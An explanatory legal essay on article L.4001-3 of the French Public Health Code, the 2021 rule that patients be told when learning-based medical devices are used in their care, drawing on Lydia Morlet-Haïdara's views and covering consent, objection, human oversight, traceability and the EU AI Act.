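# Lydia Morlet-Haïdara on the duty to tell patients about algorithms in France's 2021 bioethics law

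## What does article L.4001-3 require, and what has Morlet-Haïdara written about it?

Article L.4001-3 of the French Public Health Code requires health professionals to make sure that patients know when certain artificial intelligence (AI) systems play a part in their care. Parliament created it through article 17 of the *Loi no 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021 relative à la bioéthique* (2021), a bioethics law best known for opening medically assisted reproduction to female couples and unmarried women. Agnès Firmin Le Bodo, who chaired the special committee on the bill in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of Parliament, remarked at a hearing in 2019 that AI was about to enter a bioethics law for the first time. Firmin Le Bodo added that it was entering "from the angle of algorithms", and that this alone could raise some questions.

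Parliament used the term "algorithmic processing" in article 17, and the words "artificial intelligence" appear nowhere in it. Algorithmic processing means data processing inside a medical device by an algorithm that learned from massive data. A medical device is a product, possibly software, that its maker intends for a medical purpose and that EU law regulates as such. One example is a program trained on a large archive of mammograms to mark suspicious areas on new ones.

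### Morlet-Haïdara's post and texts

Lydia Morlet-Haïdara is a private-law scholar who directs the Institut Droit et Santé, a health-law research unit in Paris that belongs jointly to Université Paris Cité and Inserm, France's national medical research institute. Inserm (2019) and the university appointed Morlet-Haïdara as director from 1 September 2019, and Inserm's *Décision portant renouvellement d'une unité mixte de recherche* (2024) extended the appointment to 31 December 2029. Université Paris 8's conference programme *La place du patient dans l'environnement numérique* (2022) lists Morlet-Haïdara as a *maître de conférences*, roughly a senior lecturer, with the qualification that French academics need to supervise research.

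The earlier of Morlet-Haïdara's two relevant texts is a contribution to a round table on innovation, digital technology and AI in health. It appeared in the *Journal de Droit de la Santé et de l'Assurance Maladie*, no. 33, dated 1 July 2022, on pages 51 to 57, according to Grafiati's bibliographic listing, *Littérature scientifique sur le sujet « Intelligence artificielle – Santé »*. The institute runs that journal, which has more than six thousand subscribers according to Hcéres' official evaluation of the unit, *Rapport d'évaluation de l'unité IDS* (2024). The later text is a set of slides dated 20 June 2024, Morlet-Haïdara (2024), *La regulation de l'intelligence artificielle en sante en France et en Europe*. In an undated podcast on a related subject, MedShake Studio's *IA en santé le patient oublié*, Morlet-Haïdara discusses how small a part patients play in the development of medical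 AI. The episode also discusses a finding that 45% of professionals do not tell their patients that they use AI.

Every view of Morlet-Haïdara's described below comes from the 2024 slides. They are speaking notes, so a judgement such as "disappointing" can appear without the reasoning that a journal article would supply. Morlet-Haïdara spoke from them at a debate that two Brazilian research centres organised, one at the Fiocruz foundation and one at the University of São Paulo. Fernando Aith, who directs the São Paulo centre, wrote up the event in *IA em saúde e os desafios para proteção de direitos dos pacientes* (2024). The write-up fills some gaps in the slides, but it mixes Morlet-Haïdara's points with those of the other speaker, Hannah van Kolfschooten of Amsterdam. It also makes at least one mistake, placing in the Public Health Code a rule that a machine may never decide alone. Morlet-Haïdara's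 slides attribute that rule to French and European data protection law, and article L.4001-3 does not state it.

### Two older rules: the duty to inform and consent to care

French doctors had to inform their patients and obtain their consent long before anyone legislated on algorithms. The modern form of both duties dates from the law of 4 March 2002 on patients' rights, which the French call the Kouchner law after the health minister of the time.

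The first is the duty to inform, in article L.1111-2 of the Public Health Code. A doctor must tell the patient about the investigations and treatments on offer, their purpose, their foreseeable risks and the alternatives. The doctor is excused only in an emergency or when informing the patient is impossible. Because the rule concerns what the patient knows, a doctor who operates competently can still breach it by failing to mention a serious known risk.

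Article L.1111-4 covers consent to care. A booklet on consent from Grenoble École de Management quotes the core of the rule from the 2002 law, which is that no medical act or treatment may go ahead without the person's free and informed consent, and that the person may withdraw it at any time. Consent is informed only if the patient has heard about the possible treatments, their benefits and their possible side effects, so this second rule depends on the first. Consent is free only if the patient is not pressured, physically constrained or rushed, because a patient needs time to get past the first emotion and think.

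Neither rule was written with software in mind, and both are hard to apply to AI. When a radiologist reads a mammogram with the help of a detection program, the mammogram is plainly an investigation, so the patient must be told about it and agree to it. The program could be part of that investigation, in which case the patient should perhaps be told about it too, or it could be equipment, like the screen that displays the image, which doctors don't mention. In the slides, Morlet-Haïdara treats AI as just a tool for care, which needs no separate consent, but reads article L.1111-2 as already requiring the doctor to tell the patient about it. On this reading, the 2021 article confirms an existing duty.

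If that is right, patients were already entitled to know, and the new article settled a doubt about it. That is useful because the general duty concerns treatments and their risks, and a doctor could argue in good faith that it doesn't cover a background program that poses no distinct risk. After 2021, that argument no longer works for the devices that article L.4001-3 covers.

### The article, paragraph by paragraph

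The enacted text has four short numbered paragraphs. It is in the part of the code on the health professions, away from the articles on patients' rights. In the English version published by French Business Law, the articles just before it concern the public health tasks of health professionals and the e-mail address that they must give to their professional order. The wording fits this placement, since the grammatical subjects are professionals, designers, data and a ministerial order, and no sentence begins with a right of the patient.

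**Paragraph I** sets out the duty towards the patient. It binds the health professional "who decides to use" the device, so the duty depends on a person's choice in the course of care. This is easy to apply to a dermatologist who opens an application to assess a mole, but harder when a hospital has installed a program that runs on every scan automatically and the radiologist finds its output already on the screen. The paragraph has no separate rule for the hospital.

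The article covers only uses that serve an act of prevention, diagnosis or care. Because prevention includes people who are not ill, such as those who attend a screening programme, the text uses the term "the person concerned" rather than "the patient". Software that only plans operating-room schedules is not covered, because it serves no such act for any particular person.

The article covers only tools that are medical devices and contain an algorithm that learned from massive data. A dose calculator that applies a formula typed in by a programmer may well be a medical device, but the article does not cover it because its algorithm did not learn from data. The paragraph does not specify how much data counts as "massive". An earlier version of the bill did not have the medical-device condition. Berta (2020), *Amendement no 1469*, applied to any algorithmic processing trained on massive data,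 inside a medical device or not. Philippe Berta, the member in charge of this part of the bill, proposed it, and deputies adopted it at the bill's second reading. How much the condition narrows the article in practice depends on how many medical AI systems are medical devices, and Morlet-Haïdara says that most are.

Once these conditions are met, the professional must ensure that the person "has been informed" of the device's use and, *le cas échéant*, of the resulting interpretation. A colleague or perhaps a leaflet could inform the person of the device's use, but the professional is responsible for ensuring that this happens. The paragraph does not specify when, because Parliament dropped the word "beforehand" from an earlier draft. French Business Law translates *le cas échéant* as "where appropriate", which sounds as though the doctor may choose whether to share the interpretation. The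 phrase literally means "if the case arises", which would require the doctor to share the interpretation whenever the device has led to one. The second reading seems better to me given ordinary French legal usage, though the text does not exclude the first.

The paragraph does not list what the patient must be told, and it requires nothing in writing. By contrast, Article 16 of the *Loi no 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021 relative à la bioéthique*, on genetic testing, requires express written consent before the test, lists four matters that the person must first be told about, and lets the person revoke consent at any time without formality. The next article, which covers algorithms, requires only that the person be aware of the algorithm. This difference supports Morlet-Haïdara's view that L.4001-3 does not require consent.

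Under **paragraph II**, other professionals "concerned" must know that a colleague has used algorithmic processing, and must have access to the patient data it used and the results it produced. A surgeon who receives a radiologist's report could therefore find out that a program contributed to it and check which data the program used. The weakness is that the paragraph doesn't specify who must inform the surgeon or provide access, which could be the radiologist, the hospital or the software company. It also gives the patient no access. An earlier draft also required traceability, which means keeping records of the data a system used and what it produced.

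**Paragraph III** is the only one addressed to industry. It requires designers of the processing to ensure "the explainability of its functioning for users". Explainability means being able to give someone an understandable account of how a system works or why it produced a result. The paragraph covers how the processing works but not why it produced an individual result. It does not define "users", but Morlet-Haïdara thinks the user is more likely the doctor than the patient.

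**Paragraph IV** requires the health minister to establish, by order, the nature of the devices in paragraph I and how professionals may use them. The minister must first seek the opinions of the Haute Autorité de santé, which assesses treatments and medical products, and the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), the data protection authority. This is a considerable delegation, because the order could settle which tools count and under what conditions, the points on which paragraph I is vaguest. However, the duty to inform appears to apply even before the order is issued. In its legal note *Intelligence artificielle en santé bien l'utiliser et bien se protéger*, the Paris public hospital group AP-HP tells professionals who work with specialised AI that article L.4001-3 obliges them to inform the patient.

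### The bill's passage, 2019 to 2021

The AI provision began as article 11 of the government's bill, which a special committee of the Assemblée nationale (2019) was examining in September 2019. Each chamber read the bill twice and a joint committee met, but the chambers did not agree on a common text. The Assembly took the bill up again in June 2021. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Derrière la PMA se cache l'IA* reported that article 11 had gone through with little notice, on about ten amendments, while the headlines were about assisted reproduction. On 29 June the deputies adopted the final version, Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi relatif à la bioéthique* (2021), under the constitutional procedure that gives the Assembly the last word. The Constitutional Council ruled on 29 July, and the president promulgated the law on 2 August.

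### Morlet-Haïdara's verdict

Morlet-Haïdara approves of the article as a rule on information. She credits French law with protecting patients on a point where the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, provides information only for the doctor or hospital using the system. But in her slides she calls the article's wording on human oversight (supervision by people able to question, disregard or stop a system) and its treatment of explainability "disappointing". On explainability, she concludes that the patient has no guaranteed right to an explanation. She ends by saying that much in the French and European rules remains to be specified before they can work in practice.

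## What must patients be told, and can they refuse?

Morlet-Haïdara thinks doctors do not need consent to use AI, but she wants patients to know about it early enough to object. The law offers less support for her second position than for her first.

### Why patients do not consent to the tool

Morlet-Haïdara asks whether using AI is one of the acts that require the patient's consent to care under article L.1111-4. She answers that at first sight it is not, because AI is only a tool. Article L.4001-3 also refers to the professional "who decides to use" the device, and she concludes that since the doctor makes this decision, the patient's consent is not required. She adds that the European bodies' texts do not mention such consent either.

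The argument rests mainly on the comparison with a tool. The words "who decides to use" give it less support, since a surgeon also decides to operate and still needs the patient's consent. They identify who must inform the patient, without settling whether the patient has a say.

The parliamentary record supports her conclusion better, although deputies never voted on the question. *Amendement No 545* (Chiche, Bagarry and colleagues, 2021) would have required the patient's express, free and informed consent before the processing and again at every stage of it. A federation of LGBT associations had suggested the text, which fell in committee, as amendments do when deputies have already adopted another that replaces the same lines. Another deputy, Christine Hennion, proposed a consent requirement in full session on 9 June 2021. Her wording, printed in Assemblée nationale's *Articles, amendements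 et annexes* (2021), required "free, specific, clear and unequivocal" consent, with an exception only for emergencies.

In the debate recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Séances du mercredi 9 juin 2021* (2021), Hennion argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, required such consent, above all where an algorithm analyses and reuses data. Berta replied that article L.1111-4 already satisfied the principle of prior consent. Adrien Taquet, the secretary of state who spoke for the government, agreed with Berta. Hennion answered that L.1111-4 probably concerned the diagnosis rather than the data processing, and then withdrew the amendment.

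Berta's reply could mean that consent to the X-ray covers whatever software reads it, as Morlet-Haïdara holds, or that L.1111-4 already requires consent to the software itself, which she denies. The French authorities have since agreed with her. In *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle en contexte de soins*, a working document of the Haute Autorité de santé and the CNIL, Renner, Valois and colleagues (2026) advise professionals not to demand specific consent for AI in routine care. They consider it a complex procedure that suits few cases, partly because patient and professional are not on an equal footing. They also report the CNIL's view that consent is not the legal basis for processing health data in this setting, so Hennion's argument from the GDPR would fail today. However, French civil law requires consent to voice recordings that identify a person, so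 a doctor whose software records the consultation to draft the notes needs the patient's agreement to the recording.

Morlet-Haïdara limits her conclusion to the present. She writes that patients may one day have to consent to acts of care carried out by autonomous AI, without saying when. This reservation follows from her premise, because a program that reads a scan and decides the treatment with no doctor involved is no longer a tool that somebody uses to perform the act, and L.1111-4 would apply to what the program does. For now, Renner and colleagues consider that the law forbids fully automated decisions about a patient's care. However, the GDPR allows automated decisions on a few grounds, including the person's explicit consent. Consent could therefore matter again under the GDPR, though Renner and colleagues doubt that this ground suits medical care.

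### Two pieces of information

L.4001-3 requires that the patient be told about the use of the system and the resulting interpretation. Morlet-Haïdara treats the interpretation as something the patient learns afterwards, and calls this information essential when the doctor's and the program's analyses diverge. Her slides give no reason, but a likely one is that a patient who hears only the doctor's conclusion does not know that the program reached a different one, and so has less reason to ask for another opinion. When the two agree, the program's result adds little to the diagnosis that the patient hears anyway.

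The article does not make clear whether the interpretation it refers to is the program's output, such as "no fracture", or the doctor's reading of that output. Taquet told deputies that a radiologist would communicate both the device's results and their own interpretation of them. Communicating both fits Morlet-Haïdara's concern about disagreement.

She also asks on the slide, without elaborating, who gives the information and with what training. The question of training came up as early as June 2021, when Le Quotidien du Médecin reported the opinion of David Gruson, founder of the organisation Ethik-IA, that general practitioners were probably the doctors most affected. The newspaper remarked that doctors would first have to identify which of their products contain algorithms and understand how these work. Otherwise they could not tell a patient that a glucose monitor, for example, contains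 a trained algorithm.

### How "beforehand" left the text

For about a year, the draft article required the professional to inform the patient beforehand (*au préalable*). The special committee added the words at second reading, and Berta's amendment of June 2020 already contains them.

On 25 May 2021, Isaac-Sibille (2021) accepted in *Amendement No 418* that patients should know about the algorithm, but argued that telling them beforehand clashed with how several specialties work. Radiologists, ophthalmologists and laboratory doctors often meet patients only after analysing their images or blood samples, and may not decide to use AI until they are doing the analysis. Telling patients beforehand would therefore require an extra appointment before every examination, even though the doctor might not use AI.

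The committee was not persuaded. Three days later, Berta (2021) rewrote the article in *Amendement No 1042*. One stated aim of the new version was to keep the duty to inform the patient before use. The committee adopted it, and the amendments of Isaac-Sibille and of Chiche and colleagues fell.

The government took up Isaac-Sibille's point in full session on 9 June, with an amendment deleting the words *au préalable*. Taquet explained that the right moment to tell the patient depends on the act. A patient who is to receive an artificial pancreas must hear about the algorithm first, because the implantation is surgery and requires free and informed consent. Hennion had pointed out minutes earlier that such a device does not rely on massive data, so it may not have been the best example. In radiology, he said, the professional would mention the AI when giving the results. The patient could then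 ask another professional to interpret them, and the final decision would take the patient's preferences into account. The text that the Assemblée nationale sent to the Senate the next day no longer contains the two words, though Le Quotidien du Médecin was still quoting the old wording the week after the vote.

Isaac-Sibille's objection is convincing if the law required a personal conversation before every blood test, but weaker if it only required a line on the appointment letter saying that the laboratory may use AI. Parliament could have kept the word "beforehand" and accepted such a notice as sufficient.

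Morlet-Haïdara nevertheless reports a consensus that patients should be told about AI before the act of care, along with some doubt and poor practice. The doubt comes from the deletion of two words from article L.4001-3. The consensus is easier to understand if, as she argues, the general duty to inform patients in article L.1111-2 already covers AI. Doctors must fulfil that duty before carrying out the investigations and treatments they propose, so on her reading the deletion did not remove the duty to tell patients beforehand. Taquet's distinction is also less clear than it sounds, because an X-ray is an investigation and needs consent just as surgery does. The difference is that the software runs after the X-ray, when the patient has already agreed to everything that will be done to their body.

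### Can a patient object?

Morlet-Haïdara writes that informing patients beforehand should allow them to oppose the use of AI. This is compatible with her conclusion that no consent is necessary, because a rule may let doctors proceed without asking and still oblige them to stop if the patient objects. Her slides describe this arrangement for the collection of health data in France, where the law presumes consent but patients may object, which requires them to know about the collection.

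The difficulty is that article L.4001-3 contains no right to object, so the right has to come from somewhere else.

Under L.1111-4, the patient may decline the X-ray, with or without software, and the doctor must respect that. A patient who accepts the X-ray but refuses the program that reads it has to rely mainly on data protection law. Renner and colleagues list the GDPR's right to object among the rights of patients, and consider that fair and accessible information combined with a right to object is enough in most situations. But the GDPR right concerns the processing of personal data, not the method of diagnosis. The patient must also give grounds relating to their own situation, so simply disliking AI might not be enough. Even when the patient gives such grounds, the hospital may continue if it shows compelling legitimate grounds that override them.

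Refusal also has a practical limit. Renner and colleagues warn that if a hospital publishes a list of its AI systems, patients may refuse them in advance, although some are now indispensable for certain procedures. They recommend training staff to explain the system's benefits and what the patient may lose without it. If a scanner cannot produce a usable image without its software, a patient who refuses the software in effect refuses the scan. Where a radiologist can switch off the detection program, the patient can have the scan without it, and a doctor who respects the patient's wishes would presumably agree. But that depends more on the doctor and the equipment than on L.4001-3. Morlet-Haïdara's remark is more convincing as an explanation of why early information is useful than as a description of a right the article grants.

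### Does the AI Act forget the patient?

Four articles of the AI Act bear on Morlet-Haïdara's claim that it informs the user and forgets the patient.

She has Article 13 in mind, which requires the makers of high-risk systems to give instructions to the deployer, the Act's term for a person or body that uses a system professionally. Her slides mention the system's limits, the risk of errors and the origin of the data, but patients don't have to be given any of this information.

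Article 26(11) does require deployers to inform people when a high-risk system makes decisions about them or helps to make them. But the duty applies only to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and AI medical devices usually count as high-risk by a different route, through the EU's product-safety rules. Renner and colleagues therefore read the duty as excluding medical devices. The annex does include systems that rank emergency calls, sort patients in emergency care or assess eligibility for public health services. It is a little strange that the Act entitles patients to know when a program set their place in the emergency queue but not when one read their mammogram.

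Under article 50, people who deal directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot that asks about symptoms, must be able to know that they are doing so. This doesn't cover a patient whose scan is processed by software that the patient never deals with directly. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but it too covers only systems listed in Annex III.

So she is right about the devices that L.4001-3 covers, but her statement is too broad for other AI in hospitals. Her conclusion on the slide is broader still, because there she says that "European law" in general forgets the patient. The GDPR requires a hospital to tell patients why it processes their data, who receives the data and how long it keeps them. A patient could learn from such a notice that software handles the images, but not what the software concluded, so the French article adds something on that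 point.

### What the 2026 guidance tells professionals to say

Renner and colleagues propose three levels of information, rising with the risk to the patient and the patient's ability to exercise rights in response.

| Level | Who receives it | Form and timing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All patients | A poster, welcome booklet or website, available before care |
| 2 | Patients whose care involves a particular system | A standard sentence in the examination report or an entry in the medical record |
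| 3 | Patients for whom the system poses a specific risk, or who could exercise rights if told in time | Full information before use |

Their model notice for the first level tells patients that AI systems "may be used" to improve their care and directs them to the website or reception desk, but does not mention objecting. For the second level, they suggest a sentence saying that a named system and version helped produce the report and that a named doctor validated it. The third level covers, for example, care that rests mostly on a program's prediction, with no other clinical data that a human could check.

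This partly answers Morlet-Haïdara's question about who informs patients, because the institution provides the general notice and the professional adds what concerns the individual. The document states that professionals must understand the systems before they can discuss them with patients. It also recommends keeping a record that the patient received the information.

On timing, it is closer to Taquet than to Morlet-Haïdara. The sentence about a particular patient's care normally comes with the report, after the program has run. Anyone who wants to object before then has to act on a poster about possible AI use. The poster alone probably does not satisfy L.4001-3, because the article requires the person to know that the device is actually being used.

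Two other recommendations are hard to reconcile with the law. The document says that "technical" AI, such as image-sharpening software, generally needs no individual notice. L.4001-3 has no such exception, and this software may well be a medical device trained on massive data. The ministerial order could settle this, but in February 2026 the authorities were still drafting the texts that will implement the article. The document also advises professionals to focus their explanations on the expected benefits, such as safety and speed, to avoid alarming patients. That is understandable, but a patient who hears only about benefits would not learn about the errors that the maker must disclose to the doctor.

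There is little evidence on what doctors tell patients. A July 2025 survey by the Fédération hospitalière de France, which represents public hospitals, found that 65% of the 110 participating institutions already used AI in their regular work, but it did not measure whether patients were told. The 45% figure from the podcast with Morlet-Haïdara is consistent with her complaint about poor practice, but it is a share of professionals, so it cannot show how many patients remain uninformed.

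### An example: the missed fracture

Suppose a woman falls on her wrist and goes to an emergency department where software checks X-rays for fractures. The software marks no fracture, but the doctor sees a thin break on the image and decides to put the wrist in a cast.

Before the X-ray, the doctor must explain the examination to the patient and get her agreement. On Morlet-Haïdara's reading, the doctor should also mention the software then, which takes one sentence, but L.4001-3 allows the doctor to mention it later. The doctor would find it hard to invoke the emergency exception to the general duty for a conscious patient with a sore wrist, and L.4001-3 has no emergency exception.

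After reading the image, the doctor must tell the patient that she has a fracture and what the treatment options are, as was required before 2021. The doctor must also tell her, if she has not already been told, that a program examined the image. This duty depends on use, so it applies even if the program was wrong and played no part in the diagnosis. *L'intelligence artificielle au chevet des malades* (2024), a manifesto by France Assos Santé, the French federation of patients' associations, reports a similar view from Charlotte Barot, an AI analyst at the CNIL. She says the 2021 law calls for a notice even when an algorithm is only partly used.

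It is less clear whether the doctor must tell her that the program found nothing. A doctor could argue that no interpretation "results" from the device when the doctor made the diagnosis by eye. The wording permits this argument, but accepting it would withhold the information in the very case where Morlet-Haïdara finds it essential, and would contradict what Taquet told deputies. The safer course is to say something like, "The software didn't flag anything, but I can see a break here, and that is what I'm treating."

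The written report needs the same care when the doctor has disagreed with the AI. The model sentence from Renner and colleagues names the system and mentions a validating doctor, so using it in this case would suggest that the two had agreed. Elsewhere, they recommend that doctors record a disagreement with the AI and the reasons for it in the patient's file where necessary, but they do not say that the doctor should tell the patient.

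In this case the disagreement changes little for the patient, who gets her cast either way. It would matter more if the program had marked a fracture and the doctor had dismissed it as a shadow and sent her home. If she knew about the mark, she could ask a second doctor to look at the image in time for the bone to heal properly.

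## Does the article secure human oversight, traceability and explanation?

The doctor in the wrist example caught the fracture by looking at the image as well as the software's result. Article L.4001-3 did not require that, although the government's two stated aims for the provision were to inform patients and to keep a human involved. Morlet-Haïdara thinks the final text serves that second aim poorly.

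### Where the human guarantee came from

In *Pilotage par les données et l'IA en santé* (August 2022), Gruson traces the principle of a "human guarantee" to Ethik-IA, which has promoted it since 2017. When Gruson testified to an Assemblée nationale inquiry before the bioethics bill, a deputy described Ethik-IA as seeking a third way between overprotection and deregulation. Gruson also wrote a report with the computer scientist Claude Kirchner for the CCNE, the national ethics committee on life sciences and health. The CCNE took up the principle in its opinion 129 of September 2018, on the revision of the bioethics law.

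Gruson explained the "human guarantee" to deputies in September 2019 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 30*, 2019). He said humans should supervise an AI system at critical points, which vary by system, but not at every step, because that would block innovation. Once a hospital had started using a program, a "human guarantee panel" of doctors, other staff and patients would meet every two or three months. It would take 20 or 30 files that the AI had processed and ask how the staff would have handled them without it.

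Such a panel would find frequent errors more easily than rare ones. If a program is wrong in 1% of cases, a random sample of 30 files has about a 26% chance of containing at least one error. A panel that reviewed 30 files every two months would see 180 in a year, which raises the chance to about 84%. If the program is wrong in 0.1% of cases, the chance over a year is only about 16%.

Gruson's idea is therefore largely quality control over time. Morlet-Haïdara describes the principle more simply, as always having a human beside the machine, and this version concerns each patient's care. Patients need both, because a panel that meets in March can't help someone whose scan the program misread in January, and a doctor who checks every scan may never notice that the program keeps missing the same unusual kind of tumour.

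### Does the enacted text contain it?

Gruson claims that article 17 of the 2021 law imposes the human guarantee on everyone who designs or uses AI in health care. He acknowledges that the article does not use that term, and that Parliament defined supervision less precisely than the duty to inform. In his view, the general principle belongs in the documents that accompanied the bill, and the law itself contains the principle's practical consequences. He finds these in paragraph II, which gives other professionals access to the data and results, and in paragraph III, which requires designers to ensure explainability. In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Quelle responsabilité pour le médecin*, the lawyer Cécile Théard-Jallu similarly reads the article as a means of keeping humans in control of the machine.

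Morlet-Haïdara writes that the article is "supposed" to put the principle into practice, but that its wording is disappointing. She does not explain why in her slides, but the enacted text supports her. Access to a program's result and an explanation of how the program works both help a surgeon to question the result, but neither obliges anyone to check it. The article also does not require that the professional be able to disregard or stop the program. Gruson also describes human supervision under the control of the Haute Autorité de santé and the CNIL, but the article only requires these two bodies' opinion on the ministerial order.

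Gruson's advice in 2019 counts against his later reading. He considered the bill balanced, but told deputies to write the expression "human guarantee" into the law if they wanted more protection, and they did not add it. At the same hearing, the deputy Thibault Bazin objected that the article did not quite have the virtues Gruson saw in it. Gruson also had a professional interest in the principle. By 2022 he directed the health programme of Luminess, a company that digitises hospital records and advises hospitals on the ethical regulation of AI.

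The drafts required more human control than the law does. *Amendement n° 2322* (Berta, 2019) tightened a clause of the original bill so that nobody could adapt an algorithm's parameters without a health professional. The clause disappeared when Berta rewrote the article in June 2020. One stated aim of the rewrite was to guarantee that a professional validates the results, but the new wording did not mention validation. By May 2021 the bill contained a sentence barring medical decisions based solely on an algorithm. Berta proposed deleting it, and the committee agreed.

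The explanatory note gives no reason for the deletion. The deletion does not prove that deputies wanted machines to decide alone, since data protection law already had a similar rule. But it is hard to argue that the article establishes the human guarantee when Parliament removed the sentence that expressed it most directly. In November 2022, more than a year after the law, the CCNE and the CNPEN, a national committee on digital ethics, were still recommending human control of every AI system used in diagnosis (*Diagnostic Médical et Intelligence Artificielle*, 2022).

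### The older rules on automated decisions

Morlet-Haïdara sees the idea already in two data protection rules. Article 47 of the French data protection act of 1978, as she quotes it, forbids decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 22 of the GDPR limits fully automated decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. Where it allows such a decision, the person can obtain human intervention.

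These rules apply only to fully automated decisions. Bernelin and Desmoulin-Canselier (2021), in *L'intelligibilité des algorithmes dans les systèmes d'aide à la décision médicale*, point out that most medical software only supports a decision. Because a doctor makes the diagnosis and chooses the treatment, they conclude that neither article 22 of the GDPR nor its duty to explain the logic of an automated decision applies. A hospital could therefore avoid these rules by having a doctor sign off at the end, even one who approves everything.

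Bernelin and Desmoulin-Canselier wrote most of their text in 2018, before the EU's Court of Justice ruled on automated credit scores in December 2023. Renner and colleagues conclude from this case law that human intervention must go beyond simple validation, so that the algorithm does not have excessive influence. On this view, a radiologist approving fifty normal results in two minutes would probably not count as human intervention.

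Renner and colleagues also think French law currently rules out fully automated care decisions, because no French or European text expressly authorises them. Under the Public Health Code, patients make decisions about their health together with a professional, and doctors may not give up their professional independence. A screening programme in which nobody looks at the images that the software classes as normal therefore seems unlawful to them, however accurate the software is. They call for a democratic debate on what society should allow, with safeguards such as a limit on missed cases and perhaps public compensation for harm.

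The GDPR's rule is a fairly close but less secure substitute for the sentence deleted in 2021. It allows exceptions that the deleted sentence, as Berta summarised it, did not mention. It also concerns whether a person takes part in the decision, but does not give that person the training, time or controls needed to correct the machine.

### What article 14 of the AI Act adds

Morlet-Haïdara prefers article 14 of the AI Act for those practical matters, and writes that European law "fortunately" took up the idea of human oversight. Article 14 requires a company that makes a high-risk system to design it so that people can supervise it effectively while it is in use, in order to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The company can build safeguards into the system or identify measures for the deployer to apply.

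The people who supervise the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or override a result, and to interrupt the system safely. A program that wrote its diagnosis straight into the patient's file, with no way for the doctor to reject it, would not meet these requirements. L.4001-3 does not prohibit such a design, provided that professionals can see the data and the result and the maker can explain how it works.

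Morlet-Haïdara adds that part of the duty to monitor may fall on the doctor, and concludes that human oversight is a fine principle but difficult to apply. Renner and colleagues list some of the difficulties. No standard yet specifies whether the supervisor should be the treating doctor or someone outside the team, what specialty they need, when they should step in or how many cases they should review. They propose that a human review every result that could have a major effect on care, such as one leading to an invasive procedure, with lighter checks for non-clinical uses. They also advise against letting a medical secretary validate an AI-written consultation report, because someone who was not in the room cannot tell what the software made up.

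All this takes doctors' time. In *IA et Santé* (2024), the think tank Terra Nova proposed recognizing the time doctors spend developing methods of supervision.

Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. Morlet-Haïdara's slides give 2026 as the date of application, which was the Act's general date. For AI in products such as medical devices, the Act as adopted in 2024 set the date at 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028 at the latest. Until Article 14 applies, human oversight, traceability and explanation depend mainly on L.4001-3 and the data protection rules, together with the existing rules on medical devices.

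### The danger of trusting the machine

Morlet-Haïdara also points to article 14's warning about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's results. A doctor who has seen a program get a hundred scans right may look less carefully at the next one and accept a mistake they would have caught alone. A human is then involved, as the principle requires, but the patient gains little from it.

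Serge Uzan, vice-president of the national medical council, raised the same worry at the 2019 hearing, speaking in a personal capacity. He feared that people would treat algorithms as oracles when some are full of biases. One of his examples was an algorithm tested on American women, whose diet and earlier treatments differ from those of European women. He said a doctor must be able to reject a result that conflicts with their training and with what they know about the patient.

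L.4001-3 does little to prevent over-reliance on the software. It does not require doctors to form a view before they see the program's answer, which would be the obvious precaution. Renner and colleagues recommend that hospitals explicitly guarantee the doctor's freedom to decide and encourage doctors to use their own judgement. They also advise recording disagreements with the software and the reasons for them. This helps to find the software's faults, but it could make over-reliance worse. If only disagreement has to be justified, agreeing is always less work, which gives a tired doctor another reason to agree. Their separate advice to record in every case whether the professional followed the result avoids some of this imbalance.

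### How traceability left the article

Supervision after the event depends on records. The committee's text of June 2020 required the "actions" of the algorithmic processing and the data it had used to be traceable, and gave the professionals concerned access to this information. For each type of processing, a minister would decide by order what to keep and for how long, after an opinion from the CNIL. The stated aim was to prevent the device from working like a "black box".

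Berta's amendment of May 2021 replaced this with the rule that became paragraph II. That rule gives access to data and results but does not require anyone to record what the system did. The explanatory note still cited the article's "traceability obligations" to justify the ministerial order, and Gruson was also still writing about traceability in 2022. Morlet-Haïdara's slides do not discuss the change.

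Paragraph II reduces the loss. It implies that someone keeps the data and results, because a hospital cannot give access to what it has deleted. But it does not set a retention period, and the data and results do not show everything that happened. Suppose a program that monitors hospital patients for infection raises an alarm at two in the morning, and nobody reacts until six. The result shows that there was an alarm. To find out whether it reached the nurse's screen, who dismissed it and which version of the software was running, an investigator needs a record of events. The 2020 wording would have covered at least what the program did, but the enacted wording probably does not.

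The AI Act fills part of this gap. Under article 12, high-risk systems must automatically record events throughout their lifetime. Under article 19, their makers must keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Deployers have a similar duty for logs under their control. These rules belong to the same high-risk regime as article 14, so they do not yet apply to medical devices either.

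Six months is a short time to keep logs in medicine. A patient may discover only two years later that a program missed a tumour, and by then the hospital could have deleted the log, unless the system's purpose calls for keeping it longer. Hospitals must generally keep the medical file for 20 years after the patient's last visit, and Renner and colleagues recommend storing the AI's results there, labelled as AI results. Results kept outside the file have no fixed minimum or maximum retention period. Renner and colleagues also recommend that logs show the date, time, case, result and user of each analysis, and that hospitals secure access to the logs by contract when the software runs on the maker's servers. These are recommendations, whereas the 2020 text would have created a legal duty.

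### Explainable to whom?

Paragraph III requires designers to ensure that the workings of the processing can be explained to "users". Morlet-Haïdara thinks these users are more likely doctors than patients, so she finds that patients have no real right to an explanation. By contrast, she notes, a right to transparency already exists for algorithms used by public authorities, such as Parcoursup, the platform for admission to higher education. In medicine, she adds, publishing the source code would not be enough, because people need to understand the machine's decision.

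The wording of the article supports her reading. In paragraph I, the professional "decides to use" the device, and the patient is "the person concerned". If Parliament had wanted designers to explain the processing to patients, it could have used "the person concerned" again in paragraph III.

Two failed amendments offered clearer wording. Ménard (2021), in *Amendement n° 547*, wanted algorithms to be readable and understandable to the doctors who use them. Chiche and colleagues wanted the professional to tell patients how the processing operates. Neither amendment reached a vote, so their failure is little evidence of what the majority thought. The committee's version of May 2021 had no explainability clause, and the one Parliament later added mentions neither doctors nor patients.

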